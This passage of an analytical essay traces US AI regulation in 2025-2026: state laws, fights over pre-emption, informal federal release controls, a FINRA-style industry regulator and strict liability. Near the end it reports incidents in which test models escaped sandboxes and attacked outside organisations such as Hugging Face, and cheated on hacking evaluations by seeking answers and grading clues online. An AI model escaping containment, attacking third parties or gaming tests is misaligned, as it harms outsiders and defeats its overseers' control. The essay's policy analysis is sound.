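Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators had moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the row over SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and sets up procedures for alerting the government to serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, the part of SB 1047 that The Economist had liked. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or damages of $1bn. SB 53 thus keeps the premise of SB 1047 that The Economist had dismissed, but with weaker means of acting on it.

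New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois has enacted one too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think-tank in Washington, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Economist had said much the same in April 2023. The case for transparency is more convincing than the call for a veto, because a government can ask the largest developers what precautions they take without first proving that a catastrophe is likely.

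### Republicans divide over state laws

Trump's allies wanted to stop states from regulating AI through *pre-emption*, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. They put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large bill in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the split this exposed among Trump's supporters. Technology libertarians such as Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel had an ally in Senator Ted Cruz. Nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon, who represent Trump's traditional base, opposed them.

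The proposal returned in November, and Republicans openly quarrelled over it. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quoted Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, who wanted states to keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". On December 11th Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the attorney-general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked two advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal law that would override them. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* quoted Bannon as saying that, behind the scenes, the battle over AI regulation "dwarfs everything else". It also reported objections from Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, and Senator Josh Hawley.

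The Economist discussed the split that month in a podcast, *MAGA vs machine*. In the episode's notes, it called Trump's threat to punish states a "bodyshot to federalism" and a "gift to the tech industry". It said the threat upset many of his supporters, who were worried about jobs, national security and humanity itself. Podcast notes do not carry the authority of an editorial, but the wording is striking for a free-market paper because it presents the removal of rules as a favour to one industry.

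A liberal can still make a case for pre-emption, because fifty sets of rules are a barrier to trade within a single country, and The Economist wants the EU to remove such barriers. Trump's version was weak because he had no federal rules to replace the state ones and had only asked his advisers to recommend some.

It has also had limited effect. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's firm xAI against Colorado's AI law. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing such rules six months after Trump's warning.

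### Permission to release

By then the federal government had begun to control the models themselves. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, its most capable model. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials apparently feared that the model's hacking abilities would get into the wrong hands and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. National Security Agency staff testing Mythos were reportedly impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also worried about biology, saying that somebody might "back into something that's 10 times worse than Covid".

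Transformer agreed that private companies should not decide alone who gets such abilities, but objected that no law allowed the White House to block a model and no threshold determined when it would try. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

On June 2nd Trump signed an executive order that asked AI laboratories for early access to new models and co-operation on cyber risks. The White House insisted that the order created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement". At the end of the month The Economist's unsigned article *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* said such a requirement was "exactly what now exists".

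It based this on what officials had done since the order. Earlier in June the government had put Mythos 5 under export control, after a claim that someone had "jailbroken" it, or tricked it into performing a harmful task. On June 26th it eased the control to let Anthropic share the model with 100 or so American firms and institutions. The same day OpenAI said that only a handful of "trusted partners" would get its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did better than Mythos on some benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly called OpenAI's boss, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model without approval. OpenAI then submitted a list of companies, and the government reportedly struck off some outside America.

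Anthropic was therefore under a formal legal control, while OpenAI had received a warning from a cabinet member. The word "licensing" fits both cases only if it includes informal requirements, though OpenAI evidently did not feel free to refuse.

Much of The Economist's criticism concerned the lack of rules. Nobody outside government knew which models needed permission. Trump's order promised a "classified benchmarking process" by August to measure the cyber abilities of new models, but only a handful of people at the laboratories had the security clearance to see classified material. Some secrecy may be justified, since a published test might show attackers what to try, but it also prevents most of a model's developers from learning why the government restricted it or checking whether the government was right.

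The Economist also doubted that officials could judge such things. The national cyber director's office led on policy but was losing senior staff, and the commerce department, which carried it out, had little technical expertise. The government's small pool of AI specialists had shrunk further over the previous 18 months. The article did note that, according to insiders, officials had become better at assessing claims of jailbreaking.

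Foreigners had less access than Americans, and the restrictions on them were inconsistent. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, could use Sol but not Mythos 5, although foreign employees of the approved American firms could use both. It is hard to think of a security reason to let those employees use Mythos 5 but not an ally's safety testers.

The commercial argument depended on timing, because laboratories tend to recover the enormous cost of training a model in its first few months, while it is still ahead of its rivals. The article put China's leading models, most of them open-weight and far cheaper to run, six to ten months behind America's. A one-month delay would therefore use up between a tenth and a sixth of the lead. Ball warned that companies might not build expensive data centres just to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will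 allow". Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said that many firms had already prepared to switch to Chinese models in case of more disruption.

The Chinese models also weaken, but do not destroy, the security case for restrictions. If anyone will be able to download a model as good as Mythos within ten months, the government cannot keep its abilities from attackers for long, but it can give defenders those months to find and repair flaws. Restrictions might also slow China, because many Chinese laboratories are said to train their models on the output of American models. The Economist granted this, but thought it little consolation if American laboratories slowed down too. It did not estimate the damage an unrestricted release might do, so its article makes a stronger case against the procedure than against restricting models at all.

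The procedure was certainly bad. The administration published no criteria, so neither Anthropic nor the public can tell whether the export control reflected a judgment about security or a grudge. The administration had already designated the firm a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had called its chief executive "an ideological lunatic". Under Biden's order, developers at least knew in advance what the government required of them and when. Trump's administration revoked that order and promised to free the industry from regulation, then took a greater power with no published limit. In Ball's words, federal policy went from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks. Even Sacks, who at first defended the treatment of Mythos, warned that America was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

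The three main American laboratories all saw a need for federal regulation, according to The Economist, but differed on the form it should take. Anthropic and OpenAI preferred a government agency, while Google was keener on an industry-funded body like those that govern brokerage firms and the power grid. Only Anthropic favoured a government veto over releases. The article called this ironic, given how the government had treated the company, but a company can consistently support a veto under clear rules and object to one without them. OpenAI said that the government's control over access should not become "the long-term default", and that the company was working with officials on a "repeatable process".

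### The position at the end of 2026

Congress has still not set a federal standard for frontier models. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

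The states have gone further. In September Newsom signed two laws on the independent auditing of AI, which SB 1047 had also proposed. Pre-emption remains in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the group had contested every federal attempt at it since December 2025. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

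## What rules does it propose now, and do its arguments hold?

The Economist now favours an industry-run regulator that would test frontier models before their public release, under government supervision. In April 2026 it described a similar scheme and listed its faults, but in early July it endorsed the idea. The plan would improve on the controls the government improvised in June, but the industry could capture its own regulator. The plan also addresses dangers that begin at release, whereas several models attacked outsiders that summer while still in testing.

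### April: a scheme with "grave problems"

The Economist responded to Claude Mythos in the leader *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* on April 16th 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced the model. It thought the model's hacking skills could threaten banks and hospitals in the wrong hands. Anthropic had limited access to about 50 big firms, which could use the model to strengthen their defences. The Economist gave up on laissez-faire but rejected nationalisation, because engineers can change employers and computing power is a commodity.

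It then described a scheme that might work, in which trusted users would get the most powerful models early. Before a laboratory could sell a model widely, the government could demand certification from industry-led bodies that had tested the model for different uses. America would avoid the long process of creating a new regulator, laboratories could charge premium prices, and China would find the models harder to copy.

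The Economist criticised this scheme as harshly as most critics would. It said limited release would entrench the big AI firms and create a two-tier economy, in which insiders could protect themselves while "outsiders would have to hope for the best". Lobbyists, it added, would have immense opportunities under the "most openly corrupt administration" of modern times. It also asked what would happen if defences took a long time to build or proved impossible, and how anyone could enforce the rules on open-weight models. It left these questions unanswered, so the April leader does not endorse the scheme.

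### July: why a block cannot last

By the time *America should not imprison frontier AI* appeared, the government had banned Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and then lifted the ban. The Economist expected such licensing to continue and wanted a proper system for it.

The Economist began its argument with America's short lead over China's mostly open-weight models. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, already matched the best American models of the previous generation. A chip shortage and American efforts to stop *distillation* (training on a better model's outputs) might delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, but The Economist thought the delay would last "months, or a year at most". America could ban Chinese models, but their makers would still have a vast home market.

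The forecast soon looked cautious. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3 later in July, and it nearly matched the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many had expected. Many observers suspected Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. If they are right, Kimi K3 is also evidence that restrictions could slow China down.

The Economist also argued that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. It said that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would cause chaos. The leader gave no evidence for the general claim, but Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, soon provided an example. The firm said it had used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyber-attack because the safeguards on American models got in the way,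 a story that Kahn's newsletter listed among Fortune's reports. Defenders plainly need good models too. But the argument is about holding back several generations of models, so it doesn't count against a delay of a few months. The leader also did not consider that valuing gradual change is a reason to slow the development of models.

The last part of the argument was that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then "stand back", because evaluating a model is "a technical problem" and the private sector has more expertise. The point about expertise is convincing. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), agrees that existing government systems are unsuited to detecting the risks. The federal centre that tests AI models lost its director in July after about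 three months.

The claim that evaluation is purely technical is harder to accept. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the maximum, results carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate can go out of date when the system changes. When measurements are this unreliable, whoever decides what counts as a pass also decides how much risk the public bears. Politicians therefore have to stay involved after they first set the level of risk.

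### How an industry-run regulator would work

An *industry-run regulator* is a body that an industry funds and staffs to set and enforce standards under government supervision. The Economist pointed to finance and electric power as models. American finance has the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

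Google had proposed something similar for AI about a week before the July leader. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) described an "industry-backed organization" that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. On July 14th Sir Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a fuller plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He also pitched it to The Economist, which called it "similar to our own thoughts" in a leader that week, *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence*.

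The Economist's own outline is short, so Hassabis's details help to show how the process might work. Suppose that an American laboratory has finished a model called Heron:

1. Elected leaders have already decided what risks they will accept. For example, no public model may help an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. Heron scores above the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so the laboratory submits it 30 days before the planned release. A university's smaller model would score below them and skip the process.
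3. The regulator's staff test Heron for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, with help from government laboratories on matters of national security. Heron refuses to help with weapons, but it quickly finds flaws in hospital software.
4. Hospitals, banks and software firms get Heron first and use it to repair their systems. This is a *staggered release*, in which vetted institutions receive a model before the public does.
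5. The regulator then clears Heron for everyone, while a government agency checks that the regulator is doing its job.

The submission period and the benchmarks come from Hassabis's plan, while the political decision about risk and the staggered release come from The Economist's leader. Under Hassabis's plan, laboratories could at first decline to take part. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in America. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood this pragmatism but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, as well as independent audits.

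The July leader did not say who would choose the first users, how long they would have the model to themselves, or what would happen to a model that failed. As a result, it answered only some of the objections from April:

| Objection in April | Answer in July |
|---|---|
| Lobbying and corruption | Partial: politicians would stop bargaining with individual firms, but lobbyists could turn to the new body |
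| A two-tier economy | Partial: privileged access would be temporary, but with no stated limit |
| Weaker competition | None |
| Defences that take too long or prove impossible | None |
| Open-weight models outside the rules | None: their existence became a reason not to block American models |

According to Ojha, in *Please Look Up*, the regulator Hassabis proposes would cover powerful models whether they were American or foreign, open or proprietary. This only partly deals with open-weight models, because it could stop a company in America from selling a service built on an untested Chinese model but would do little about somebody who downloads the model and runs it at home. A developer can monitor conversations on its own servers and intervene, but not when people run the model themselves, as The Economist explained in a March 2026 briefing, *An AI disaster is getting ever closer*. The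 rules would still cover the American laboratories, which usually reach new and dangerous abilities first.

### Would the industry capture it?

FINRA's record gives The Economist reason to worry. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's warning label for high-risk firms. FINRA gave none of them the label in the first year it could. SLCG is not a neutral judge, because it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, but Bennett is a former insider.

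An AI regulator could be easier to capture than FINRA, which has thousands of member firms. A handful of companies would pay for the AI body and employ most of the people qualified to work there. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Steele (2026) concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

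The big laboratories might also benefit from rules that are too strict. They already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through complicated certification, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. That would protect a startup only until it builds a model good enough to compete with the leaders', which is when competition matters most.

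The obvious remedy is to give outsiders a majority on the board, as FINRA does. But the small news site Bureaucracy Times reported in November 2026 that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives take control of its board, which would reverse a safeguard dating from a 1996 enforcement action against its predecessor. Nguyen and colleagues would instead have AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what "safe" means, and have independent institutions carry out the evaluations. This is a better protection than anything in The Economist's leader, though somebody else would have to pay for the standards, and the system would be only partly industry-run.

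The best defence of The Economist's position is that the alternatives were poor. The government lacked testers and had been improvising rules. Even David Sacks, an opponent of licensing, saw merit in Hassabis's idea. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that this administration will accept. That is a good reason to start with such a body, but not to leave the companies in charge of its standards.

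### Countries without frontier models

The mid-July leader was mostly about countries that depend on American and Chinese AI. The Economist feared that both powers would restrict access for economic and strategic reasons as well as safety. It thought a state-backed attempt to catch up would be "doomed", because OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $100bn and governments are bad at risky research. France and Germany announced a rival to Google, Quaero, in 2005, but few people remember it.

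The Economist advised countries to build data centres, which would let them process sensitive data at home and switch to open-weight models if America cut them off. The main obstacles are permits and electricity. Connecting a new data centre to the grid takes an average of three years in Britain and India, and two in America. A nine-month delay harms a project's finances almost as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill, according to Carnegie Endowment figures cited in the leader. The Economist also wanted countries to bargain with whatever the AI industry needs from them, such as Taiwan's chipmaking or the Dutch firm ASML's machines. A speaker at a CFR event similarly advised European leaders to bargain with such choke points rather than pursue full independence.

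Most of this is sensible, but it does not fit well with the safety plan. The open-weight models that would serve as insurance are mostly Chinese, and The Economist offered no way to bring them under its proposed regulator. It also suggested that, in return for data centres, AI companies might promise a country the same models as Americans get. Such a promise is worth little if the American government can override it with export controls, as it had done with Fable a month earlier.

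Hassabis told The Economist that if America acted alone, other countries would adopt its system, and the newspaper thought he might be right. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to hesitate to accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments. In its early July leader, The Economist also wanted to draw on foreign expertise, including that of Britain's AI Security Institute, but thought Trump was unlikely to share control.

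### Attacks before release

On July 21st OpenAI said that an unreleased model had escaped from a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. The model had found an unknown flaw in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it offline. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked outsiders after human error left them connected to the internet. The Economist's *Should AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta be treated like the...*, an August article comparing laboratories to people who keep wild animals, counted six occasions. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, mentions three incidents, so the two articles may have counted different things. Britain's AI Security Institute, which allows internet access in its tests, recorded 19 attacks on people and organisations unconnected to the tests. Meta reported a similar case on August 6th.

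MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, explain that OpenAI's models had been trying to cheat on a set of hacking challenges by looking online for the answers and for clues about the grading. Nobody was monitoring the models, and they had all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying to break out.

A check before release would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the models were still in testing. The August article called the plans of Hassabis and his rivals "good" but insufficient, and noted that the attacks happened during the kind of tests Hassabis wanted. This is a serious problem for the July leader's argument, which treated release as the dangerous moment and testing as the remedy. A regulator that examined every frontier model would run more of these tests.

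But it could also make them safer. It could require live monitoring and stronger sandboxes, and hold outside testers to the same standards, as the August article recommended. Nguyen and colleagues would guarantee it access to models that companies use only internally. Hassabis's version could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

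MacCarthy and Beier think better sandboxes might have contained OpenAI's models, but a sufficiently powerful model could escape from even the best sandbox available. They therefore want rules that cover research and development itself. The Economist's 2023 programme of disclosure and inspections would have covered more of the work inside laboratories than the July plan does, and restoring those inspections would fill much of the gap. The release check would still help against the danger that prompted it, people misusing a model once it is available to them.

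### Liability without fault

The August article also discussed who should pay when a model attacks somebody. A subtitle on the reprint in The Nightly, an Australian news site, says that developers "should be held accountable", but the text attributes the specific proposal to Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI. The article reads as reporting and is not marked as a leader, so it is safer not to treat Weil's proposal as The Economist's policy.

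Weil wants *strict liability*, under which a victim need only show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. In an ordinary accident case, the victim must also show that the defendant was careless. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. OpenAI would likewise have to compensate Hugging Face even if OpenAI's sandbox had met the highest standards of the day.

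Rune Kvist, who runs a company that insures AI firms, told The Economist that American law depends on intent, so if no human meant to hack anyone, there may be no crime. Victims' ability to sue for damages is also limited, according to the article. Kvist called this "unacceptable", though wider liability would bring insurers more business.

Strict liability would cover harm before and after release. It would also give laboratories a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of, since they know their models best. A liberal paper could find this attractive, because it makes companies pay for the damage they do without making them ask permission first. But compensation comes only after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. A victim must also trace the attack to a particular model, which would be difficult if thousands of people had copies.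 Liability is therefore a useful addition to testing but can't replace it.

Existing law may prove stronger than the August article suggested. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### A "morally binding" commitment

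In July the Trump administration considered an independent regulator of its own, with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It settled instead for a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29th. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it.

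The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and *alignment*, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. They also promised to commission outside evaluations, to have an independent board committee review progress, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems.

Like The Economist's plan, the commitment relies on private expertise. It improves on the July leader in one respect, because controls on hacking can apply before release. But it has no common regulator or staggered release, and elected leaders do not set a level of acceptable risk. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, complains that the audits go to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier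 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more favourable, calling the commitment in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered.

The Economist's reporting shows how easily companies can weaken voluntary promises. In its March briefing, it noted that Anthropic had just loosened a policy against releasing potentially dangerous models and now promised only not to be the first to sell them. Government supervision is the part of The Economist's plan that would make such retreats harder, but the September commitment leaves it out.

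A closer match may still emerge. OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On December 1st Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced a separate proposal, under which companies would have their AI safeguards independently examined every year and would report publicly on them.
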